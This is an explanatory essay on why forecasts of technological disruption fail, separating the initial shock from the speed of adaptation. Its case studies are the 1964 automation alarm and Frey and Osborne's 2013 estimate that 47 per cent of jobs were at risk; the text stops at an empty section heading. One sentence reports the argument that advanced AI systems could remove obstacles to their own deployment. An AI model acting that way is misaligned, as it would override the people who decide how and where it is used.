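# Do forecasts of technology disruption err on the initial shock or on the speed of adaptation?

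## How a forecast of disruption can go wrong

A forecast of technological disruption predicts that a new machine or technique will do serious harm by a certain date, such as putting many people out of work, bringing down an institution, or filling public debate with falsehoods. Such forecasts are about as old as industrial machinery, and many have failed, with the harm arriving decades late, at a fraction of the predicted size, or not at all.

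Broadly, these forecasts failed either because the forecaster exaggerated the initial shock or because the shock was real but people and institutions adapted faster than the forecaster assumed. If forecasters have repeatedly exaggerated the shock, readers have a reason to discount the next forecast's claims about the technology. Where fast adaptation explains the failures, they have a reason to ask whether people will adapt as fast again.

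In the nineteenth century, both promoters and opponents of railways commonly expected trains to replace horses. Yet *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* recounts that the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905. Trains were fast and cheap between stations, but horses still had to cart goods to and from the stations, so more rail freight meant more work for horses. The railways also used horses to move wagons around their own yards. This extra work came with the trains and owed little to later adaptation, so the forecasters were wrong about the initial effect of railways on the demand for horses.

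The initial shock is the harm or displacement a technology would cause by a given date if nobody responded. Adaptation means the responses that offset the shock once it begins or people see it coming, such as new jobs, retraining, new rules, technical defences and changed habits. Adaptation speed is the rate at which those responses remove the harm, for example the share of displaced workers who find new jobs each year.

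Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, make nearly the same distinction. They describe a causal chain that runs from the development of an AI capability, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and then a wider impact. They use "adaptation" to mean reducing the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread. In one of their examples, a criminal uses an AI model to write convincing phishing emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train people to spot the emails, or keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less. None of these measures changes what the model can do or how available it is. Adaptation can come before or after the harm, and it seldom happens entirely by itself. Pedestrian deaths in Britain, for example, fell partly because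 walkers grew more careful, but also because of speed limits and road safety campaigns.

### Four factors and four errors

The initial shock has three parts. Capability (K) is the share of the relevant tasks that the technology can perform. Adoption (U) is the share of those tasks for which the technology is in real use by the date in question. The direct effect (X) is the displacement or harm per unit of use, before any response. If A is the share of the shock that adaptation has offset by then, the harm that people actually experience is

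realised impact = K × U × X × (1 − A)

Public debate often fails to separate these factors. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outdo radiologists within five years was a claim about K, but his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on the other factors. People make the same mistake with estimates of exposure, which measure how much of an occupation's work a technology could do, not how many jobs will be lost. Anyone who reads an exposure figure as a forecast is assuming, usually without noticing, that U and X are 1 and A is 0. In a 2026 study of AI's effects on the labour market, the AI company Anthropic cites a well-known estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

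Because the factors multiply, logarithms turn the overall miss into a sum. With f for the forecast value and o for the outcome,

ln(forecast ÷ outcome) = ln(K_f ÷ K_o) + ln(U_f ÷ U_o) + ln(X_f ÷ X_o) + ln((1 − A_f) ÷ (1 − A_o))

Each term is zero if the forecaster got that factor right, positive if the error made the predicted harm too high, and negative if it made the predicted harm too low.

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster finds that a machine can do half the tasks in an occupation and predicts that half the jobs will be gone in ten years. Ten years later, the machine can do 40 per cent of the tasks, and employers use it for a quarter of those. This use displaces half as much work as the forecaster assumed, and four fifths of the displaced workers have found other jobs. The remaining fifth make up 1 per cent of the occupation's original workforce.

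| Factor | Forecast | Outcome | Error (natural log) | Share of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, K | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Adoption, U | 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 35% |
| Direct effect, X | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 18% |
| Left after adaptation, 1 − A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 41% |
| Realised impact | 50% | 1% | 3.91 | 100% |

Adaptation is the largest single error, at about 41 per cent of the miss, but the three errors that make up the shock add up to 59 per cent. Whether the forecast erred more on the shock or on adaptation therefore depends on whether those three errors are counted together or separately.

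Logarithms are useful here because the shares of the error due to the shock and to adaptation then do not depend on which is corrected first. In percentage points, the order changes the shares. Correcting the shock first lowers the forecast from 50 per cent to 5, which leaves adaptation only 4 of the 49 points of error. Correcting adaptation first lowers it from 50 to 10, so adaptation accounts for 40 of the 49.

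The method has limits. A changes with time. If half of those still out of work find a job each year, A is 0.5 after one year and 0.75 after two, so a statement about adaptation needs a date as much as a statement about adoption does. The logarithm is also undefined if adaptation removes all the harm. Bernardi and colleagues allow for a worker whose compensation exceeds the lost wage, which would put A above 1. A clumsy response can also add to the damage, which makes A negative. Finally, the method shows only which part of a forecast was wrong, and finding the reason requires further investigation.

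### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

The standard account of how technology affects employment comes from the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, writing in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019. They distinguish three effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect occurs when cheaper production lets the economy grow, which raises demand for labour in the tasks that machines have not taken over. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand when new tasks appear in which people have the advantage. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, gives the example of power looms, which replaced master weavers and created work for the technicians and engineers who kept the looms running.

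The displacement effect is part of the initial shock. K and U determine how many tasks pass from workers to the technology, and X determines how much work is displaced with each task. Reinstatement belongs in A, because new tasks employ people displaced from old ones. The productivity effect falls partly under the initial shock and partly under A. If cheaper output raises demand enough for the same trade to keep its workers, each unit of use displaces less work and X is lower, as happened with horses. If the growth occurs elsewhere in the economy and displaced workers move there, it counts towards A.

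These effects need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation always lowers labour's share of the value produced, and that it may lower the demand for labour even while productivity rises. They attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. So the shock had grown while an important part of the adaptation had weakened, and a forecaster who took A from the postwar decades would have been too optimistic.

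Disputes about AI and jobs often stem from different assumptions about reinstatement. Smith observes that many people in the technology industry expect AI to take any new tasks as well, and that Acemoglu tends to assume the new tasks will be bad ones, such as misinformation and cybercrime. Smith thinks both may be wrong. Both are assumptions about A, and evidence about the models' capabilities does little to settle them.

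### Why the outcome alone does not settle the question

If the harm turns out to be 1 per cent, we can't tell from that figure alone whether adoption was slow or adaptation was fast. With K at 0.4 and X at 0.5, as in the invented example, the same result could come from 5 per cent adoption with no adaptation, 25 per cent adoption with four fifths of the harm offset, or complete adoption with 95 per cent offset. The difference matters for the following decade, because nearly all of the shock is still to come if adoption is at 5 per cent, while most of it is over if adoption is complete.

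Current evidence on AI is ambiguous in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but that AI had produced no visible effect on the economy as a whole. The lack of a visible effect is equally consistent with slow integration and with the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which gains stay hidden while firms reorganise around a technology and show up later.

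Even the boundary between the two can blur. If a licensing rule that keeps a machine out of hospitals predates anyone's worry about the machine, it is ordinary friction and lowers U. If lawmakers wrote the rule because the forecast alarmed them, it is adaptation, although the usage figures are identical. (Bernardi and colleagues draw the line differently here, and treat limits on who gets access to a system as changes to its diffusion.)

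Another problem is that U and A depend partly on the same institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects on the economy will take decades because invention, product development and adoption can each go only so fast. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that diffusion requires changes to organisations and business models, as the electrification of factories did, and sometimes to institutions, laws and norms. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) likewise attributes the modest effects of generative AI so far to labour markets that adjust slowly and firms that take time to reorganise.

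Slow institutions are usually reassuring because they reduce the shock, but they also take longer to retrain people, rewrite rules and build defences. In the invented example, suppose inertia halves both adoption, from 0.25 to 0.125, and the share of harm offset, from 0.8 to 0.4. The realised impact then rises from 1 per cent to 1.5. A forecaster who expects slow adoption and quick adaptation should therefore explain why their speeds would differ. There may be a good reason, since slow adoption gives people time to prepare. The reverse combination is the worrying one, where a technology spreads without waiting for institutions but the response still has to wait for them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the argument that advanced AI systems could remove obstacles to their own deployment, which would raise adoption (U) without obviously raising the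 share of harm offset (A). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make societies resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested.

A forecast can also be self-defeating, meaning that it causes the preparation that makes it false. The sociologist Robert Merton described the idea in 1936. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of warnings that population growth would cause mass starvation, which helped to spur the farm research that has since made such starvation unlikely. A traffic forecast can defeat itself in the same way if drivers who hear of a predicted jam take another road.

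The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was futile because any authoritative forecast changes the behaviour it describes. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that it is possible in principle to find a prediction that comes true once people have reacted to it. For example, if the chance of a disaster were always one minus the announced chance, an announcement of 50 per cent would be right.

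That reply holds only if people respond smoothly to a forecast, and governments often respond in jumps. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised Covid-19 example. Policymakers order social distancing if the announced probability of a large outbreak is above one half, and the outbreak happens only without distancing. A forecast of 90 per cent therefore prevents the outbreak and a forecast of 10 per cent allows it, and no other number would be correct either. Forecasters can avoid this by giving two forecasts, one for a world with distancing and one for a world without. Both can remain correct after they are published.

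A warning about the initial shock forecasts what will happen if nobody responds. If people do respond, the warning can be accurate even though almost no harm follows. This also means a bad forecaster always has an excuse. Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that advocates of expensive repairs for the year 2000 bug could always credit the repairs for a quiet New Year.

### What evidence can separate the errors

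Direct measures of use help distinguish slow adoption from fast adaptation, because they provide an estimate of U before anyone looks at the harm. Anthropic's study compares the tasks that a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast with the tasks for which people at work actually use its model, Claude. In computing and mathematical occupations, the theoretical share was 94 per cent and the share in use was 33 per cent. Dividing the second by the first gives a U of roughly 0.35. This figure is crude because it leaves out other companies' models, gives half weight to uses in which a person still does part of the task, and relies on a list of feasible tasks from early 2023. It is still much better than assuming that U is 1. Counts of firms that have bought a tool are weaker evidence. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on records of ChatGPT use inside companies,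 finds that adopting firms differ widely in how many employees use it, how intensively and for what, and concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment."

Comparing places that prepared with places that did not can help show whether a forecast was self-defeating. If the unprepared places came through just as well, preparation did not save the others, and the shock was small to begin with. If they suffered badly, the warning was sound. The comparison can mislead, though, because unprepared places may depend less on the technology or may use fixes that others have paid for.

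Tracking displaced people is the most direct way to measure adaptation. It distinguishes a small shock so far, in which few workers are displaced, from fast adaptation, in which many are displaced but most soon find work at comparable pay. The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, asks unemployed people about their previous job and industry. Anthropic estimates that its comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations would detect a difference of about one percentage point in unemployment. This approach misses people who were never hired, such as graduates who can't find a first job, because they have no previous occupation to report and may drop out of the labour force.

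### Amara's law

The best-known summary of how technology forecasts fail is Amara's law, which says that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was an American researcher and president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but its origin is uncertain. Matt Ridley reports in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara for more than a decade, suspects the first version appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Saffo adds that Amara did not name the law and thought of it as an observation. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider published a similar saying in 1965, about what people can do in one year and in five or ten, and already called it "a modern maxim".

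Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a 2026 column by the economist Shane Greenstein, gives a plausible economic explanation for both errors. It attributes the short-run overestimate to mundane obstacles that designers rarely see from the laboratory, such as procurement, compatibility checks, training and staff with settled routines. It attributes the long-run underestimate to the cumulative effect of many firms' experiments, which nobody could have planned. The MP3 format solved the technical problem of moving music over a network, but there were no licences or payment systems to go with it, and the industry spent years in court. Two decades later, streaming had reorganised the whole business.

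That story is mostly about adoption, and the law itself includes no cause. A forecaster can overestimate the short run either by overstating U or by ignoring A. The law also doesn't define when the short run ends. Ridley guesses that expectations turn out roughly accurate after 15 years, but without an established date, the defender of any failed forecast can ask for more time.

More importantly, Amara was describing a technology's effect, which differs from the harm left after people adapt. After another ten years in the invented example, capability has risen to 0.8 and adoption to 0.9, while the direct effect is still 0.5, so the initial shock has grown from 5 to 36 per cent. If adaptation now offsets 95 per cent of the shock, the realised impact is 1.8 per cent. If it still offsets only 80 per cent, the impact is 7.2 per cent, four times as much, and Amara's law is equally compatible with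 both results.

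## The automation alarm of 1964

Some of the earliest warnings that computers would cause mass unemployment came from people who understood the machines well. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of self-correcting systems, published *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950. According to The American Interest, Wiener likened the automatic machine to slave labour and argued that anyone competing with it would have to accept a slave's terms. He gave no date in that passage, but he expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke", and he thought office workers were no safer than factory workers.

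The economist Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable within 20 years of "doing any work a man can do", but sources disagree about when he wrote this. The American Interest gives 1956. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* cites his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, while *This week in The History of AI* cites another book, *The New Science of Management Decision*, and dates the sentence only to the 1960s. The 1960s are more likely, since both of the later datings name a text, and 1965 would put the deadline at 1985. The earlier date may reflect confusion with a 1957 lecture by Simon and Allen Newell. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), they announced that thinking machines already existed and expected extreme changes within about ten years.

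Simon's extreme forecast was about capability (K), and he didn't expect it to lead to mass unemployment. Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) discusses a 1960 essay in which Simon predicted that people would still have a comparative advantage in 1985 in flexible problem-solving and in using their senses, hands and legs. Comparative advantage means being relatively better at something, so people could keep those jobs even if machines were better at everything. Digitopoly's *An Old Result on Automation and Wages* (2019) credits Simon's 1965 book with a proof that new technology should raise average wages if capital gets cheaper relative to consumer goods. In a May 1966 letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon called automation a "bogeyman" and wrote that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment.

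### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent the best-known warning to President Lyndon Johnson in March of that year. Its members were mostly left-wing intellectuals and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. Their memorandum described revolutions in weapons, human rights and production, but concentrated on production. The signers used the word "cybernation" for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which they believed could produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour.

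"The Triple Revolution" reported that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, above both the historical and the postwar average, and predicted that this growth would speed up. It added that a durable machine could already cost as little as a third of the annual wages of the worker it replaced.

When each worker produces more, the country has to buy more to keep everyone in work. The committee estimated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year just to stop unemployment from rising. Growth had not been enough to bring unemployment down, and the official rate had stayed at 5.5 per cent or higher so far in the 1960s. The signers thought about 8 million people were really out of work, twice the official count, because many had given up looking. They credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created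 between 1957 and 1962.

The committee believed the problem was permanent, unlike an ordinary slump, for two reasons. First, most people get their income from jobs, so workers displaced by machines buy less, and the lost sales put other people out of work. Second, machines were improving faster than many workers could. The Secretary of Labor had said that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma, and as many as 30 per cent of students were on course to leave school without one. The committee concluded that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, and asked the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

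For the transition, most signers also wanted public works, housing and 100,000 extra teachers a year. Two signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, disagreed because they expected reinstatement to fail, with machines filling new conventional jobs as well.

These fears extended beyond the left. According to Conversable Economist, President Kennedy asked Congress in 1961 to retrain several hundred thousand workers, partly because of automation. The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), a record of hearings that July, contains a draft resolution calling the readjustment of displaced workers "a major problem facing the Nation". In August, President Johnson signed a law creating a commission on the subject.

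### Weak demand or new machines

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress responded to the alarm in February 1966 with its report, *Technology and the American Economy*. Its 14 members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the economist Robert Solow. The commission rejected the idea that a glut of productivity was about to make paid work obsolete, writing, "We dissent from this view." It also rejected complacency and accepted that technology had displaced particular workers in particular places.

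People disagreed about whether unemployment was caused by weak demand or by structural change, chiefly automation. The Commission blamed weak demand. It reasoned that unemployment falls only if output grows faster than productivity and the labour force combined, after allowing for any fall in working hours. Output had grown by 5.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4 per cent from 1953 to 1960, while the labour force was growing faster. The Commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising in the second period. After 1960 growth picked up to about 4.5 per cent, and unemployment fell.

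| Date | US unemployment rate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 2.9% | End of the Korean War |
| 1957 | 4.3% | Peak of the next business cycle |
| May 1961 | 7.1% | Shortly after a ten-month recession |
| Early 1964 | 5.4% | Tax cut and Triple Revolution memorandum |
| February 1966 | 3.8% | Commission's report |
| Late 1960s | 3.4% | Vietnam War |

The recovery also provided a test of whether machines had made unskilled workers unemployable. If they had, extra demand should have helped educated workers and left the others behind. Instead, the Commission found that in 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 per cent among high school graduates, and from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. The least educated also had the largest proportional fall, about 22 per cent against 7 per cent for college graduates.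 The Commission compared the labour market to a queue in which education affects a person's place, employers hire from the front, and demand largely determines how far back they reach.

Structuralists had evidence too. Commentary's *Automation and the State* cites a government estimate that technical advance eliminated over a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. It also attributes 46 per cent of the growth in non-farm employment from 1957 to 1963 to direct government hiring and another 19 per cent to government purchases. But weak private demand would also produce such figures, and teachers hired by the state are still employed. Not every mass layoff involved new machines, either. The meat-packing company Armour became a familiar example of automation after it closed six plants and dismissed about 5,000 people, yet Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*,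 observed that automation had "scarcely made an appearance" in the industry's production. Armour was closing obsolete plants to reduce excess capacity.

The productivity boom was less dramatic than the memorandum suggested. The Commission put growth in output per hour in the private economy at about 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, so 3.5 per cent was only slightly above the postwar trend. Much of the improvement on the prewar rate had come from farms. Outside agriculture, growth had risen from 2 per cent a year before the war to 2.5 per cent after it. One correspondent of the New York Review of Books objected that long averages could hide a recent acceleration. That was a fair point in 1965, but three good years were weak evidence of a permanent change.

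### How far automation had spread

Government surveys provide a more direct check on adoption. In *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966), the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the country had about 25,000 computers, which organisations used mostly for routine data processing, science and engineering. Around 7,000 of the country's 2 million machine tools, about a third of 1 per cent, ran on coded instructions. Some 400 computers helped to control industrial processes such as oil refining. Fewer than a dozen systems, some still on trial, could adjust the controls without a human operator, a capability close to what the memorandum meant by cybernation.

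An often-quoted survey of 36 major industries found that 16 were unlikely to automate in the following decade. The American Interest credits it to the Commission, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics issued the study in 1964 for a different presidential committee. An article in the New York Review of Books also attributes the finding to the Labor Department and describes it more narrowly, as no likelihood of "computerization" in those 16 industries, which could still have lost jobs to faster conventional machinery.

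The Commission examined how long inventions take to affect the economy. One of its studies, of 20 major innovations, found that the average time from technical discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after the Second World War. The Commission thought the economic effect might take another five years or so to become large. A second study, of 12 innovations in four industries, found that it took between one and 15 years for half the firms in an industry to copy the first user. Diffusion had sped up, but a discovery made in 1964 would still typically have had its main effect in the 1980s.

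The robot industry illustrates the delay. General Motors installed an early industrial robot, the Unimate, at a New Jersey plant in 1961 to move red-hot door handles. It worked, but The American Interest reports that robots did not catch on in the United States because labour was plentiful and manufacturers were wary of a costly, unproven machine. This was an error about U, whereas Simon's was about K, since no machine could do all human work by 1985.

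The memorandum's signers inferred a large technological shock from unemployment that was mostly caused by a weak economy, and then assumed the shock would grow. Most of their error was therefore about the initial shock, but its exact share can't be calculated because they didn't forecast capability or adoption by a set date.

### Whether government spending was the adaptation

The memorandum's defenders could reply that the shock was real and that government spending absorbed it. On this view, the tax cut of 1964 and the Vietnam War were the adaptation. The signers wrote that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending, which they said supported 6 to 8 million jobs directly and at least as many indirectly. That is 12 to 16 million jobs in a labour force of about 74 million. Losing all of them without replacement would have raised the unemployment rate by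 16 to 22 percentage points.

That calculation supports the demand explanation better than the technological one. Cutting a tenth of national spending without replacing it would cause mass unemployment with or without computers. If spending could keep people in work, the link between jobs and incomes had not broken.

This reading is still partly right. The Commission agreed that demand must keep up with productivity, and blamed the high unemployment of the previous decade on "passive public policy". Tax cuts that re-employed people displaced by ordinary technical progress count as adaptation, and they worked quickly. War spending is harder to classify, because Johnson didn't send troops to Vietnam in response to automation. It offset unemployment largely by luck, so a forecaster could not have counted on it.

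The timing of the fall in unemployment and the size of the growth shortfall both suggest that spending was not hiding a technological revolution. Unemployment fell from 7.1 to 5.4 per cent before the 1964 tax cut took effect. About half of the decline to 3.8 per cent therefore came before either the tax cut or the main escalation in Vietnam, although the Commission described fiscal policy as expansionary for the whole five years. The shortfall in growth during the 1950s was small, at 0.4 percentage points a year. A much larger technological shock would have needed much more demand to offset it, and should have shown up in the productivity figures.

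Adaptation was far less successful where displacement was concentrated, and this could happen even when national unemployment was low. Between 1947 and 1964 the number of farmers and farm workers fell by about 42 per cent, from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. The Commission found that too many of those who left, often poorly educated and facing racial discrimination, had exchanged rural poverty for life in an urban ghetto. In a personal introduction to the report, the Commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, added that coal mining had lost 46 per cent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, and called Appalachia evidence of the country's failure to cope.

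### Wrong or early

According to The American Interest, the serious damage from automation came after the 1973–74 recession. Wage gains went mainly to people at the top and bottom of the pay scale, while those in the middle, whose jobs were easier to automate, fell behind. Economists call this polarisation. By then the public debate about automation had largely stopped. Vietnam, civil rights and pollution had taken its place in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and politicians found it easier to blame Japan for lost factory jobs.

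In 1984, the US Office of Technology Assessment made a more modest forecast in *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*. The office expected programmable machines to reduce the number of manufacturing jobs, but not necessarily to cause high national unemployment in that decade or the next. This was much closer to what happened than anything in the 1964 memorandum.

The memorandum recognised the pressure on factory workers early, and its concern about people leaving the labour force also looks better in hindsight. Its central claim, that income would soon be separated from work, was wrong. Polarisation lowered many people's relative pay, but most still earned their living from jobs, and more than half a century later The American Interest reported unemployment of 3.6 per cent. The Ad Hoc Committee wrote that radical measures would be unavoidable "in the very near future", and that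 these were not problems for a society three or four generations away, so the claim cannot be defended by invoking Amara's law and saying that the break between work and income is still to come.

The Commission's reassurance was also limited to the next ten years, the period Congress had asked it to consider. It expected manufacturing employment to grow by 14 per cent between 1964 and 1975, assuming governments would keep unemployment down to 3 per cent. Factory job losses were becoming serious just as that period ended.

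## The 2013 estimate that 47 per cent of US jobs were at risk

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated how susceptible 702 occupations were to automation and concluded that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk. The signers of the 1964 memorandum had made no such estimate. Carl Benedikt Frey worked at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School, and Michael Osborne in the university's engineering department. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) counted more than 4,100 citations of their work by August 2019. By then, other researchers had applied the automation probabilities for US occupations to countries as different as Finland, Singapore and South Africa.

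### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne started with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt confident about and labelled each one automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable only if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They labelled 37 occupations automatable, including cashiers, paralegals and accountants, and 33 not automatable, including lawyers, dentists and clergy.

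To extend these judgements to the remaining 632 occupations, they used nine O*NET ratings of abilities and working conditions that they thought machines would struggle with. Three ratings covered perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two covered creative intelligence (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four covered social intelligence (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). They then trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that can pick up curved relationships and interactions between variables, to predict the labels from the ratings. The classifier gives each occupation a score, f, and a logistic function turns the score into a probability:

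probability of automation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 means 50 per cent, and a score of 2 means 88 per cent.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and using it to predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89 per cent of the time. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but they were still opinions and could be wrong. The final probabilities also differed from some of the labels. For example, Frey and Osborne had labelled waiters not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 94 per cent probability of being automatable.

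Finally, Frey and Osborne counted every job in an occupation with a probability of at least 70 per cent as high risk. Those jobs made up 47 per cent of US employment in 2010. Another 19 per cent of jobs were in occupations with a probability between 30 and 70 per cent, and 33 per cent were in occupations below 30 per cent. The 70 per cent threshold is arbitrary, and the 47 per cent figure depends heavily on it. With slightly different employment data, Coelli and Borland get 64 per cent of jobs at a threshold of 50 per cent and 31 per cent at a threshold of 90 per cent.

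Coelli and Borland are more worried about the labels. Accountants interview staff, interpret an organisation's results and advise its managers, so it is hard to see why the group thought machines could do all their tasks. The assumption that data would be available also left out a large part of many jobs, because skilled workers often have to collect the data themselves. Frey and Osborne described dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet occupations that need more manual dexterity tended to get higher probabilities of automation. Coelli and Borland found the same pattern with simpler statistical models and concluded that the labels were the likely cause.

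### Susceptibility and job loss

Frey can reply to critics that he and Osborne never forecast how many jobs would disappear. They described high-risk occupations as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They also listed factors they left out, including wages, the price of equipment, regulation, public resistance, and the chance that automating some tasks would free workers to do others. On this reading, 47 per cent is an estimate of capability (K) alone, so employment figures can't refute it.

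Many readers mistook the estimate for a forecast of job losses. *Oops*, a 2022 commentary by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, summarised the finding as "47 percent of jobs will be destroyed". The sociologist Michael Handel, writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the same year, called it a forecast that total jobs would fall by 47 per cent over 20 years.

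The defence is sound for the headline number, but Frey and Osborne invited the misreading elsewhere in the paper. They wrote that computers were likely to replace people in high-probability occupations "relatively soon", and that readers could treat the probability scale as "a rough timeline". They expected legal writing and truck driving to be automated soon. They also said that self-service technology had already largely replaced the work of cashiers, but the number of cashiers rose from 3.55 million in 2008 to 3.65 million in 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

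The timeline is also a weak inference, because a 95 per cent chance that a machine could do a job is little guide to when an employer will buy one. Because most occupations had probabilities near 0 or 1, Frey and Osborne predicted two waves of automation with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland think this pattern is much more likely to be a product of the method, since the logistic function pushes probabilities towards the extremes and the labels were split almost evenly.

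### Recalculations based on tasks

A natural objection is that machines replace people in particular tasks, and that people with the same job title do different things. Arntz and colleagues tested this with an OECD survey that asks workers what they do in their jobs. They modelled how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then calculated a new probability for each worker. They estimated that only 9 per cent of US jobs were at high risk. In a 2018 study for the OECD, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini also used workers' reports of their tasks, and estimated that 14 per cent of jobs across 32 countries, and 10 per cent in the United States, were at high risk.

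Coelli and Borland give a good reason to be cautious about treating 10 per cent as a correction of the 47 per cent estimate. Arntz and colleagues used a survey that sorts American workers into only 39 broad groups of occupations, and combining occupations pulls the probabilities of automation towards the middle. If one occupation has a probability of 95 per cent and another has 30, their average is about 63, and neither counts as high risk any more. Coelli and Borland think that this averaging and the survey's limited list of tasks explain most of the difference from 47 per cent, and that variation between workers in the same occupation explains little of it.

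The recalculations therefore show how fragile the original number was, but they don't provide a reliable replacement. They also still estimate only capability, so they don't cover adoption (U) or anything that happens after it.

### Employment before the pandemic

Employment data can show whether high-risk occupations fared worse than others, though not whether a machine could do the work. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, compared employment growth across occupations in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and 18 per cent in low-risk ones, and no country had a net loss of jobs. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, a policy brief on the same research, adds that countries with a higher average risk in 2012 went on to have faster employment growth. Automation risk was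 therefore a reasonable guide to which jobs would grow slowly within a country, but not to which countries would have weak employment growth.

Coelli and Borland ran a similar test on 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. Employment grew by about 7.4 per cent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 per cent in the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. When they used the full range of probabilities instead of two groups, the relationship was statistically significant. Expected growth fell from about 13 per cent at a probability of 0 to about 6 per cent at a probability of 1.

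However, most of it disappeared once Coelli and Borland accounted for an older distinction between routine and non-routine work. Routine office and sales occupations grew by only about 1 per cent, while the other broad groups grew by 11 or 12 per cent. Within those groups, Frey and Osborne's probabilities added no significant information. This undercuts their claim that existing ways of classifying jobs were inadequate for the new technology, at least over those five years.

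ITIF compared the risk scores with employment changes from 2013 to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26 between higher risk and job loss, which implies that the scores accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation between occupations. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had a 99 per cent probability of automation, grew by 16.4 per cent, while employment of recreational therapists, rated the safest occupation on the list, shrank by 8.9 per cent. ITIF strongly advocates automation and picked striking examples, but the academic studies also found a weak relationship.

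Handel examined 27 occupations that prominent writers on automation had used as examples of doomed or threatened work. Employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than US employment as a whole. It grew by 13.9 per cent in the ten occupations that earlier computers had left largely untouched, where any job losses should have come from newer robots and AI. Employment of fast food workers rose by almost 30 per cent, even though a machine demonstrated in 2012 could, according to its makers, produce 350 hamburgers an hour.

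Handel also worked out how unusual a 47 per cent fall would be. Between 1999 and 2018, 81 US occupations lost more than 45 per cent of their jobs, including word processors, file clerks and sewing machine operators. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 per cent of all jobs in 1999. Most of these occupations were small, and the causes of their decline included trade and offshoring as well as machines.

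### The Chicago Fed study of 2019 to 2024

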